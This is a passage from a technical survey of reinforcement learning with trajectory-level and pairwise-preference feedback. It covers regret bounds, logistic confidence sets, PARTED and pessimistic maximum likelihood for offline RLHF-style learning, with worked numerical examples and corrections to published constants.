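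The value of a policy is $J(\pi)=\theta^\top\bar\phi^\pi$, where $\bar\phi^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi(\tau)]$. If the transition probabilities are known, a learner can compute $\bar\phi^\pi$ and treat each policy as one action in a linear bandit. Efroni and colleagues' first algorithm follows the policy with the highest upper confidence bound, $\hat\theta^\top\bar\phi^\pi+\beta\|\bar\phi^\pi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$. Its regret over $n$ episodes is of order $dH\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. When the learner observes a reward at every step, the best possible regret is of order $H\sqrt{dn}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$. They left open whether a better algorithm could reduce this difference.

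Finding that policy means maximising a convex function over all policies, which is computationally hard in general. They instead draw a random vector $\xi$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $v^2\Lambda^{-1}$, where $v$ sets the size of the noise, and solve the MDP as if $\hat\theta+\xi$ were the true rewards. Value iteration can solve this MDP because the perturbed vector still assigns one reward to each state-action pair. The regret bound rises by a factor of $\sqrt d$, to $d^{3/2}H\sqrt n$. If the learner must also estimate the transitions, the bound becomes $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt n$, provided that $SA\ge H$.

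### One yes-or-no label per episode

Efroni and colleagues asked whether a learner could cope with feedback that depends on the trajectory through a nonlinear function. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, answered this for the logistic function. One of their examples is a robot that folds clothes. It is hard to design a reward for each movement, but easy to check at the end whether the clothes are folded. The learner receives a label $y\in\{0,1\}$ with

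$$\Pr(y=1\mid\tau)=\sigma\big(\theta^\top\phi(\tau)\big),$$

where $\|\phi(\tau)\|\le1$ and $\|\theta\|\le W$ for a known $W$.

They estimate $\theta$ by regularised logistic regression. With high probability, for all trajectories and episodes at once, the error in the predicted chance of success is at most

$$\sqrt\kappa\,\beta\,\|\phi(\tau)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},\qquad \Sigma=\kappa I+\sum_i\phi(\tau_i)\phi(\tau_i)^\top .$$

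Here $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the possible scores, and $\beta$ is of order $d^3$ for fixed $W$. The algorithm adds this amount to the predicted chance of success, together with a bonus for uncertain transitions. Up to logarithms and terms that do not grow with $n$, its regret is

$$\Big[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA}+H^2+\sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3+W^{3/2}\big)\Big]\sqrt n .$$

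The terms with $\kappa$ come from learning about the labels, and the others mainly from learning the transitions.

Because the goal is to maximize the probability of success rather than the expected score, the best action can depend on the past. Suppose the last step offers a choice between adding 0 to the score and a fair gamble between $+2$ and $-2$. If the score so far is $-2$, the safe choice succeeds with probability 0.12 and the gamble with probability 0.26. If it is $+2$, the safe choice succeeds with probability 0.88 and the gamble with probability 0.74. A policy that depends only on the current state can't choose the better action in both cases unless the state records the score.

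As with summed rewards, the optimistic policy may be hard to compute. Chatterji and colleagues give a second algorithm that runs in polynomial time, but its regret grows like $n^{2/3}$. It requires that a trajectory's features be the sum of its per-step features, and that the policies together can explore every direction of the feature space.

### A comparison of two trajectories

In *Dueling RL* (2021), Pacchiano, Saha and Lee let the learner run two policies in each round and observe only which of the two trajectories a judge prefers. The preference probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, where trajectory $\tau$ has return $\theta^\top\phi(\tau)$. Regret counts the average suboptimality of the two policies, so comparing a good policy with a bad one adds regret.

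When the transitions are known, their algorithm keeps every policy that might still be the best. A policy $\pi$ stays in the set if, for every rival $\pi'$,

$$\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi^\pi-\bar\phi^{\pi'})+\gamma\,\|\bar\phi^\pi-\bar\phi^{\pi'}\|_{\bar V^{-1}}\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $\gamma$ is a confidence multiplier and $\bar V$ collects the expected feature differences of the pairs already compared. From this set the learner picks the two policies with the largest norm $\|\bar\phi^\pi-\bar\phi^{\pi'}\|_{\bar V^{-1}}$, the pair whose difference in value is most uncertain. As comparisons accumulate, only policies close to the best survive, and the learner then pays little for either one.

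If trajectory features have length at most $B$ and $\|\theta\|\le W$, the regret is roughly $(\kappa+BW)\,d\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. In a finite MDP with unknown transitions, the leading terms are $\kappa d\sqrt n$, $H^2\sqrt{SAdn}$ and $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{Adn}$. The regret grows with $n$ at the same rate as with numerical rewards, but one-bit labels increase it through the constant $\kappa$. The algorithm is impractical because it has to search over all policies.

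### The logistic confidence set

The confidence bound for comparisons follows from the gradient and curvature of the log-likelihood. Let $x_i$ be the trajectory feature difference of pair $i$, with $\|x_i\|\le L$, and let $y_i$ be its label. For a candidate $w$, the regularised negative log-likelihood is

$$\ell(w)=-\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[y_i\log\sigma(w^\top x_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w^\top x_i)\big)\Big]+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2 .$$

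Since $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$, its gradient and its matrix of second derivatives are

$$\nabla\ell(w)=\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-y_i\big)x_i+\lambda w,\qquad \nabla^2\ell(w)=\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(w^\top x_i)\,x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I .$$

At the true parameter $\theta$, the gradient is $-\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i+\lambda\theta$, where $\varepsilon_i=y_i-\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)$ is the label minus the probability that it equals 1. This noise has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so the self-normalized bound applies with $\rho=1/2$.

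The curvature determines how far a gradient of a given size can move the estimate. As long as $w$ implies return differences within the possible range, every slope $\sigma'(w^\top x_i)$ is at least $1/\kappa$, and therefore

$$\nabla^2\ell(w)\ \succeq\ \frac1\kappa V,\qquad V=\kappa\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^nx_ix_i^\top .$$

Let $\hat\theta$ be the minimiser of $\ell$, where the gradient is zero, and suppose that it also lies in this range. Adding up the curvature along the line from $\theta$ to $\hat\theta$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

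$$\frac1\kappa\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_V^2\ \le\ (\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\big(\nabla\ell(\hat\theta)-\nabla\ell(\theta)\big)\ \le\ \|\hat\theta-\theta\|_V\,\|\nabla\ell(\theta)\|_{V^{-1}} .$$

Dividing by $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_V$ leaves $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_V\le\kappa\|\nabla\ell(\theta)\|_{V^{-1}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every trajectory feature difference $x$ then satisfies

$$|x^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)|\ \le\ \kappa\beta\,\|x\|_{V^{-1}},\qquad \beta=\frac12\sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta+d\log\Big(1+\frac{nL^2}{d\kappa\lambda}\Big)}+\sqrt{\frac\lambda\kappa}\,\|\theta\| .$$

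This has the same form as the bound for ridge regression, with the extra factor $\kappa$ and with feature differences in place of features.

If the minimiser falls outside the range in which the slopes are at least $1/\kappa$, Pacchiano and colleagues replace it with the point of the allowed set whose predictions fit best, which doubles the bound. Chatterji and colleagues point out that this projection is non-convex and may be intractable. Minimising $\ell$ over a bounded convex set from the start avoids the projection. At such a minimiser, $\nabla\ell(\hat\theta)^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)\le0$, which is enough for the inequalities above.

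### Estimating rewards and transitions separately

The confidence set does not by itself provide an offline algorithm. PEVI's regression targets include the rewards $r_h^i$, which these data lack.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, adapted PEVI to offline data that give only each trajectory's total reward by splitting the regression in two. Their algorithm, PARTED, first concatenates the features of the $H$ steps into a vector $\Phi(\tau)$ with $Hd$ coordinates and regresses total rewards on it to estimate a reward for each step. It then works backwards as PEVI does, except that the regression at step $h$ predicts only the next value $\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i)$.

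Each regression needs its own penalty. Let $\Phi_h(s,a)$ be the long vector with $\phi(s,a)$ in the block for step $h$ and zeros elsewhere. PARTED subtracts

$$\beta_1\|\Phi_h(s,a)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}+\beta_2\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^n\Phi(\tau_i)\Phi(\tau_i)^\top .$$

The first term is for the reward and the second for the transitions. Xu and colleagues state a suboptimality of order $dH^3/\sqrt n$ for linear MDPs, compared with $dH^2/\sqrt n$ for PEVI. They attribute the extra factor of $H$ to the regression on total rewards, which has $Hd$ unknown coefficients. Both rates treat the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance as a constant. That eigenvalue can't exceed $1/d$, so treating it as a constant hides the factor of $\sqrt d$ in PEVI's rate of $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt n$.

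### Different rewards with the same returns

The reward penalty in PARTED is affected by an ambiguity that no amount of data can resolve, because moving a constant $c$ from every reward at step 2 to every reward at step 1 leaves all returns unchanged. Efroni and colleagues avoid this particular ambiguity by assuming that rewards do not depend on the step.

In a linear MDP with separate rewards for each step, the ambiguity is always present. Transition probabilities sum to 1, so $\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(\mathcal S)=1$ for every state and action. A constant reward is therefore always linear in the features. The long vector

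$$\big(\mu_1(\mathcal S),\,-\mu_2(\mathcal S),\,0,\dots,0\big)$$

adds 1 to each reward at step 1 and subtracts 1 at step 2. Its inner product with $\Phi(\tau)$ is zero for every possible trajectory, so no behaviour policy can produce data in that direction.

The simplest case has two steps, with one state, one action and the feature 1 at each step. Every trajectory then has $\Phi(\tau)=(1,1)$. After 100 trajectories, with $\lambda=1$,

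$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|(1,1)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{201}}\approx0.10,\qquad \|(1,0)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{\frac{101}{201}}\approx0.71 .$$

The norm for the total falls towards zero as $n$ grows, but the norm for the reward at step 1 never falls below $\sqrt{1/2}$. PARTED's reward penalty uses one-step vectors such as $(1,0)$, so it can't shrink to zero in a linear MDP with two or more steps. Xu and colleagues' neural-network theorem assumes that the data cover every direction of the long feature vector, which no dataset can do with the features of a linear MDP. Chatterji and colleagues' exploration condition fails for the same reason if every combination of step, state and action has its own coordinate.

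The ambiguity does not affect the choice of policy. If the learner's rewards are too high by $c$ at step 1 and too low by $c$ at step 2, every Q-value at step 2 is too low by $c$, and the errors cancel in the Q-values at step 1. The greedy action in each state is unchanged, and so is the value of every policy. However, the shifted rewards may be negative or greater than 1, so PEVI's truncation to the usual range of values could introduce errors.

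### Uncertainty about a whole trajectory

A penalty on the total avoids the ambiguity, but value iteration can't apply it because the norm of a sum doesn't split into a separate term for each step. An action at step 2 can make the whole trajectory more or less uncertain, depending on the features at step 1. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, describe the same obstacle for online bonuses, where the learner would need to know the whole trajectory before the episode begins.

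By the triangle inequality, the sum of the one-step norms is at least the norm of the total. Subtracting the sum therefore still gives a valid lower bound, and value iteration can handle it because it splits into one penalty per step. The second algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues uses such a sum as its bonus. But in the two-step example, the sum is 1.42 and the norm of the total is only 0.10, and their ratio grows without limit as data accumulate. This problem affects only the reward. The data still contain every transition, so an algorithm can still penalize uncertainty about the transitions separately at each step.

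Random perturbation avoids this difficulty in the online setting. With $v=1$ in the same example, the noise in each one-step reward has a standard deviation of 0.71, but the two noise terms almost cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.10. Value iteration can use the perturbed rewards because each belongs to a single step, and the total still varies by the right amount.

A random draw makes the estimate optimistic only with some fixed probability. That is enough for an online learner, which draws again in each episode. An offline learner chooses a policy only once, so it needs a lower bound that holds with high probability. Pessimistic MLE, introduced in 2023, obtains this bound by penalising the mean features of a whole policy.

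### Return differences and the choice of pairs

Comparisons do not determine the overall level of returns, so a lower confidence bound on $J(\pi)$ alone has no meaning. The learner can bound only the difference between $J(\pi)$ and a reference policy's value, and the relevant elliptical norm is that of $\bar\phi^\pi-\bar\phi^{\mathrm{ref}}$.

Coverage then depends on how the data collectors paired trajectories as well as on which trajectories they recorded. If both trajectories in a pair have the same summed features, then $x=0$ and either label is equally likely. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, warn that this can happen when both trajectories come from the same policy and it has become nearly deterministic. They recommend pairing a trajectory from the latest policy with one from an older policy. An offline learner can't choose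 its pairs, and even a large set of pairs may contain little information about the differences that matter if the trajectories in each pair are nearly identical.

### The link constant and the horizon

Comparisons of very unequal trajectories are also uninformative, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. The information that one label carries about the difference in returns equals the slope $\sigma'$ at that difference:

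| Difference in returns | Probability of preferring the better trajectory | Slope $\sigma'$ | Comparisons needed for the same precision, relative to a difference of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

Returns can differ by as much as $H$, and Wu and Sun give the exact link constant for the Bradley-Terry-Luce model over that range:

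$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\sigma'(H)}=2+e^H+e^{-H}.$$

This is about 22,000 for $H=10$ and 485 million for $H=20$. If the confidence bound is proportional to $\kappa/\sqrt n$, keeping it constant requires $n$ to grow like $e^{2H}$. Pacchiano and colleagues define $\kappa$ over differences up to $BW$, but two feature vectors of length $B$ can be $2B$ apart, so the differences can reach $2BW$. Covering that full range roughly squares $\kappa$.

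The factor $\kappa$ reflects the worst case, but the actual data may be much more informative. Suppose the two actions in the 104 comparisons, with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, have returns that differ by 0.5. An ordinary 95 per cent interval for the difference has a margin of about 0.4. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=1/\kappa$, the bound derived above gives a margin of about 1.0 if differences of up to 1 are possible, and about 29 if differences of up to 5 are possible, although the actions and comparisons are the same. The proof uses the slope at a difference of 5 for every pair, although the slope for these pairs is 0.235. Since 2023, several groups have tried to reduce or remove the dependence on $\kappa$.

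Rescaling the returns to lie between 0 and 1 would reduce $\kappa$ to about 5, but it would also assume a less reliable judge. Under the same logistic function, the judge would prefer a perfect trajectory to a worthless one only 73 per cent of the time. That may describe some human raters, but it is a poor description of someone checking whether a robot folded the clothes.

### Online work after 2022

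Online research has since made these methods computable and extended them to larger models. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) extends learning from summed rewards to linear MDPs, with regret that does not depend on the number of states. For comparisons in linear MDPs, Wu and Sun gave the first algorithm with both polynomial running time and regret of order $\sqrt n$. It perturbs the reward estimate with noise shaped by the trajectory feature differences, and collects a label only when random draws of the reward disagree about a pair. With about $\sqrt n$ labels in $n$ rounds, for example, its regret grows like $n^{3/4}$, and no algorithm can improve how this trade-off depends on $n$. Pavlovic and colleagues extended the approach to kernel models, which can have infinitely many features. Their regret bound still contains $\kappa$ and grows more slowly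 than $n$, for example like $n^{5/6}$ when the kernel's $j$th eigenvalue falls like $j^{-3}$.

Other recent algorithms start with fixed data and then continue learning online. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) use expert demonstrations to narrow the set of policies before asking for comparisons. Their regret bound for a fixed number of online rounds falls to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. In *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) start from an offline set of comparisons, possibly from an unreliable rater, and then explore online to find the best policy.

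## 2023: a lower confidence bound learned from trajectory comparisons

An offline learner with a confidence set for the reward parameter can score each policy by the lowest value that any parameter in the set gives it, then choose the policy with the highest score. Zhu and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 and called it pessimistic MLE (maximum likelihood estimation). They were motivated by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fine-tune a language model on human judgements. In RLHF, the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and a labeller picks the better of two responses. The same method works for comparisons of trajectories over $H$ steps if the learner already knows the transition probabilities.

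### The estimate and its confidence ellipsoid

Each record contains two trajectories that start from the same state, and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the judge prefers the first. Zhu and colleagues assume one reward vector $\theta$ for all steps, and they restrict it to the set $\Theta_B$ of vectors whose length is at most $B$ and whose coordinates sum to zero. With $x_i$ for the trajectory feature difference of pair $i$, the estimate is

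$$\hat\theta\in\arg\min_{w\in\Theta_B}\ -\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[y_i\log\sigma(w^\top x_i)+(1-y_i)\log\sigma(-w^\top x_i)\Big].$$

In the single-step case $x_i$ is the difference between two feature vectors, and nothing else changes. The covariance matrix is

$$M=\lambda I+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nx_ix_i^\top .$$

It averages over the pairs where the matrices of earlier sections took sums, so norms based on $M^{-1}$ are larger by a factor of $\sqrt n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

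$$\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_M\le\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon=C\sqrt{\kappa^2\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\lambda B^2}\,,$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\kappa$ is the link constant. Taking $\lambda$ of order $\kappa^2(d+\log(1/\delta))/(B^2n)$ makes the two terms equal, and $\epsilon$ then shrinks like $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$.

The proof uses the curvature and gradient of the log-likelihood, as in the online setting, but needs no factor of $\log n$. In an offline dataset the pairs do not depend on the labels, so the label noise is independent across pairs and a standard tail inequality for quadratic forms applies. If later pairs depended on earlier labels, this step would fail and the proof would need the self-normalized bound again.

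Zhu and colleagues state the result with $\gamma=1/\kappa$, and the printed values of $\gamma$ need correcting. The single-step lemma gives $1/(2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB})$, where $L$ bounds the length of a feature vector. The trajectory lemma gives $1/(2+e^{-2HLB})$. To check them, recall that the logistic slope at $z$ is $1/(2+e^{z}+e^{-z})$, which falls as $|z|$ grows. A trajectory feature difference adds and subtracts $2H$ vectors of length at most $L$, so $|w^\top x_i|\le2HLB$ for every $w$ in $\Theta_B$. The smallest possible slope is therefore

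$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2HLB}+e^{-2HLB}}\,.$$

The printed trajectory value lacks the growing exponential. It can't be right, because it always exceeds 1/3 and the slope of the logistic curve is never more than 1/4. Setting $H=1$ shows that the single-step lemma should also have $2LB$ instead of $LB$. Both proofs in the appendix use the correct ranges.

With $H=10$ and $LB=1$, the printed formula gives 0.5, while restoring the missing term gives about $2\times10^{-9}$. Because the radius $\epsilon$ is proportional to $1/\gamma$, a reader who used the printed lemma would underestimate the number of comparisons needed by a factor of more than $10^{16}$.

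### The worst-case value of a policy

Let $\bar\phi^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_h\phi(s_h,a_h)\big]$ be the expected summed features of a policy, so that $J(\pi)=\theta^\top\bar\phi^\pi$. Pessimistic MLE subtracts a fixed reference vector $v$ from these features and takes the worst parameter in the ellipsoid:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\|w-\hat\theta\|_M\le\epsilon}w^\top(\bar\phi^\pi-v)=\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi^\pi-v)-\epsilon\,\|\bar\phi^\pi-v\|_{M^{-1}} .$$

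The closed form follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as it did for the critic of Zanette and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues also require $w\in\Theta_B$. The closed form drops this requirement, which can only lower the minimum, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The learner returns the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximizes $\hat J(\pi)$.

Suppose, for example, there are two features and 100 pairs, of which 90 differ by one unit in the first feature and 10 by one unit in the second. For small $\lambda$, $M$ is close to $\mathrm{diag}(0.9,\,0.1)$. Let $\hat\theta=(0.5,\,0.7)$ and $\epsilon=0.2$. A policy that gains two units of the first feature over the reference has an estimated advantage of 1.0, a norm of $2/\sqrt{0.9}\approx2.1$ and a lower bound of about 0.58. A policy that gains two units of the second feature has a higher estimated advantage, 1.4, but its norm is about 6.3 and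 its lower bound only about 0.14. Pessimistic MLE therefore ranks the first policy higher.

The guarantee follows from three short steps. Write $J_v(\pi)=J(\pi)-\theta^\top v$, which shifts all values by the same amount, and split the suboptimality:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J_v(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J_v(\hat\pi)\big].$$

1. The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$.
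2. The last bracket is at most zero whenever the ellipsoid contains the true $\theta$, since $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ is a minimum over the ellipsoid.
3. For the first bracket, let $w$ be the worst parameter for $\pi^*$. Both $w$ and $\theta$ lie within $\epsilon$ of $\hat\theta$, so they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the bracket by $2\epsilon\,\|\bar\phi^{\pi^*}-v\|_{M^{-1}}$.

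Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\epsilon\,\|\bar\phi^{\pi^*}-v\|_{M^{-1}} .$$

Jiang and Xie describe this as a general feature of lower confidence bounds, where the guarantee for the learned policy depends only on how much the bound underestimates the optimal policy's value. As with PEVI, any comparison policy can replace $\pi^*$.

The second step holds even though the learner used the data to choose $\hat\pi$, because whether the ellipsoid contains $\theta$ does not depend on the policy. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) relies on the same property for two judges who label the same pairs, for instance with one judge for each of two reward functions. It uses the lemma of Zhu and colleagues to build one ellipsoid per judge. The judges' labels may depend on each other in any way, as long as each judge follows the Bradley-Terry-Luce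 model.

The argument requires rewards that are linear in known features. For nonlinear reward functions, such as neural networks, Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the confidence bound with an extra term that depends on the function's curvature and does not shrink as $n$ grows. Applied work often avoids this by treating the last layer of a trained network as a fixed feature map. For example, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) assumes a linear reward on such features and takes the worst case over the same kind of ellipsoid.

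### The reference vector

Comparisons provide no information about a component that all trajectories share, and without $v$ the penalty would include it. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one state and two actions, whose features are $\phi(a_0)=(1,1)$ and $\phi(a_1)=(1,0)$. Every comparison has the feature difference $(0,1)$ or its negative, so $M=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda,\,1+\lambda)$. Without a reference vector, the norm for $a_0$ is

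$$\|(1,1)\|_{M^{-1}}=\sqrt{\frac1\lambda+\frac1{1+\lambda}}\,,$$

which grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. With $v=\phi(a_1)$ the relevant vector is $(0,1)$, and its norm is $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$, which is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

They also remark that subtracting a constant vector does not change the induced policy. This is true for the greedy policy, but the penalties depend on $v$, so the pessimistic choice can change. In the same example, let $\lambda=0.01$ and $\epsilon=1$, and suppose the estimate for $a_0$ is 0.5 higher than for $a_1$. Without $v$, the penalties are 10.05 for $a_0$ and 10 for $a_1$. They nearly cancel, so the learner picks $a_0$, as a greedy learner would. With $v=\phi(a_1)$, the lower bound on the advantage of $a_0$ is about $0.5-1.0=-0.5$, so the learner picks $a_1$.

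This caution is useful when $v$ is the expected summed feature vector of a known policy, such as a hospital's current practice. Replacing $\pi^*$ with that policy in the theorem makes the right-hand side zero, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned policy is at least as good as the known policy, however few comparisons there are.

### Where plain maximum likelihood fails

Zhu and colleagues show that the penalty is sometimes necessary by constructing a problem with one state, four actions and $\theta=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. The data contain $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ and one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$.

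| Action | Features | True reward | Elliptical norm for large $n$ and $\lambda$ near 0, with $v=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $(1,1,0)$ | −0.9 | about $\sqrt n$ |
| $a_2$ | $(1,0,0)$ | −1 | about $\sqrt n$ |
| $a_3$ | $(0,0,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | $(0,1,0)$ | 0.1 | about 1 |

The best action is $a_4$, which never appears in a comparison, but its reward equals the difference between the rewards of $a_1$ and $a_2$, which the data cover well. The first coordinate of $\theta$ affects only the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. If the judge gets that comparison wrong, which happens with probability $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$, maximum likelihood makes the first coordinate positive, and the greedy policy picks $a_1$ or $a_2$, at a loss of at least 1. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the greedy policy's expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. The bound is conservative, since the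 expected loss approaches 0.27 as $n$ grows. The loss persists because more comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ can't correct the wrong label.

The estimate still converges in the norm $\|\cdot\|_M$, because that norm gives the first coordinate a weight of only $1/n$. Convergence of the reward estimate therefore does not guarantee a good policy. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), which applies the method to groups of people with different preferences, calls it well established that plain maximum likelihood can leave an unbounded suboptimality gap.

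With pessimism, the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the norm in the table. Since $\epsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the penalties for $a_1$ and $a_2$ stay roughly constant, while the penalty for $a_4$ goes to zero. The suboptimality is at most a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with $n$ from 10 to 500, repeating each sample size 100 times. As $n$ grew, the estimation error in the norm $\|\cdot\|_M$ fell and the loss of the pessimistic policy tended to zero, but the greedy policy stayed poor. The simulation probably used a much smaller radius than the theorem prescribes. With $C=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and the corrected $\gamma$, the theorem's radius is about $700/\sqrt n$, so the lower bound for $a_4$ would stay below zero until $n$ reached about 50 million. Until then the learner would pick $a_3$, whose lower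 bound is exactly zero, and lose 0.1 each time.

### The matching lower bound

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better worst-case rate in $n$ and $d$. They consider all single-step problems in which the norm for the optimal policy, with $v=0$ and $\lambda=0$, is at most $\Lambda$. For $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and $n$ at least of order $d\Lambda^2$, every algorithm has a suboptimality of at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem in this class.

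The construction uses $d/3$ equally likely states with three actions each. In every state, $a_1$ is either better or worse than $a_2$ by the same small amount $\Delta$, and both are compared with $a_3$. Only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve $a_1$, so each state has about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ of them. If $\Delta$ is of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, that is too few to tell reliably whether $a_1$ is better or worse than $a_2$. The learner therefore chooses the wrong action in a constant fraction of the states, and in each of them its choice is worse than the best action by $\Delta$.

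The upper bound has the same form with an additional factor of $\kappa$. Zhu and colleagues describe pessimistic MLE as optimal up to constant factors, which is correct if $\kappa$ counts as a constant. In their hard problems all rewards are close to zero, where the logistic curve is steepest, so the construction does not show whether a factor of $\kappa$ is necessary. These problems also have only one step, so they do not show how the bound must grow with the horizon.

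When a dataset contains rankings of $K$ items, a learner can fit a ranking model directly or split each ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, as the developers of the language model InstructGPT did. Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism works with both estimates. In their simulations with $K=4$ and $K=9$, fitting the ranking model directly gave the smaller error.

### Line by line against PEVI

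The proof that Jin, Yang and Wang gave for PEVI has the same structure, but the algorithms themselves differ at almost every line.

| Line of the algorithm | PEVI | Pessimistic MLE |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | $H$ ridge regressions, one per step, on reward plus estimated next value | one logistic regression on the labels |
| Covariance matrix | one per step, from $\phi(s_h,a_h)$ | one in total, from trajectory feature differences |
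| Penalty | $\beta\lVert\phi(s,a)\rVert_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ for each state and action | $\epsilon\lVert\bar\phi^\pi-v\rVert_{M^{-1}}$ for each policy |
| Truncation | to between 0 and $H-h+1$ | none |
| Choice | best action in each state, from step $H$ back to step 1 | best whole policy |
| Transitions | unknown | known |
| Multiplier of the norm, using summed covariance | order $dH$ | order $\kappa\sqrt d$ |

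The multiplier has no extra factor of $\sqrt d$ because no penalty enters a later regression. The learner estimates $\theta$ once, so the proof only has to control the noise in that regression. The multiplier also has no factor of $H$ because each label is 0 or 1, but the horizon still enters through $\kappa$ and through the length of $\bar\phi^\pi$, which can be $H$ times that of a single feature vector. The two multipliers are not directly comparable, since PEVI's penalty also covers the error from learning the transitions.

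### Why backward recursion fails

Value iteration works because the best action in a state depends only on what can happen from that state onward. The penalty in pessimistic MLE violates this condition because it depends on $\bar\phi^\pi$, which sums features over all steps and averages them over all trajectories. The best action in one state can therefore depend on the policy's actions in a state that never occurs on the same trajectory.

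Suppose a process moves to a left or a right state with probability 1/2 each, and the learner then chooses one action. A safe action has features $(0.5,0)$ in both states. A risky action has features $(0.6,1)$ on the left and $(0.6,-1)$ on the right. Let $\hat\theta=(1,0)$ and $v=0$. Suppose also the data determine the first coordinate so well that only the second contributes to the penalty, at 0.4 per unit.

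| Left | Right | Expected features | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | $(0.5,\,0)$ | 0.50 |
| risky | safe | $(0.55,\,0.5)$ | 0.35 |
| safe | risky | $(0.55,\,-0.5)$ | 0.35 |
| risky | risky | $(0.6,\,0)$ | 0.60 |

Taking the risky action in both states is best, because errors in the second weight cancel. But a learner that considers each state separately compares $0.6-0.4=0.2$ with 0.5 and chooses the safe action. Even a learner that scores whole policies would get stuck at the safe policy if it changed the action in one state at a time.

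The best policy may also have to randomise. If two actions in the same state have features $(0.5,1)$ and $(0.5,-1)$, either action alone has a lower bound of 0.1, but a fair coin flip between them has a lower bound of 0.5. PEVI's greedy step always returns a deterministic policy, so it could not find this mixture.

### A concave problem in the occupancy measure

With known transitions and a finite number of states and actions, the learner can still find the best policy efficiently. It treats the probability of being in each state and taking each action as the unknown, instead of the policy itself. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. These numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. A set of non-negative numbers $q_h(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when

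$$\sum_aq_1(s,a)=\mathbf 1\{s=s_1\},\qquad \sum_aq_{h+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,q_h(s,a)$$

for all states $s$ and $s'$ and every step $h<H$, where $s_1$ is the starting state. The equations state that probability flows forward according to the transitions. They are linear in $q$, and so is the expected summed feature vector,

$$\bar\phi(q)=\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The learner therefore solves

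$$\max_q\ \hat\theta^\top\big(\bar\phi(q)-v\big)-\epsilon\,\big\|\bar\phi(q)-v\big\|_{M^{-1}}$$

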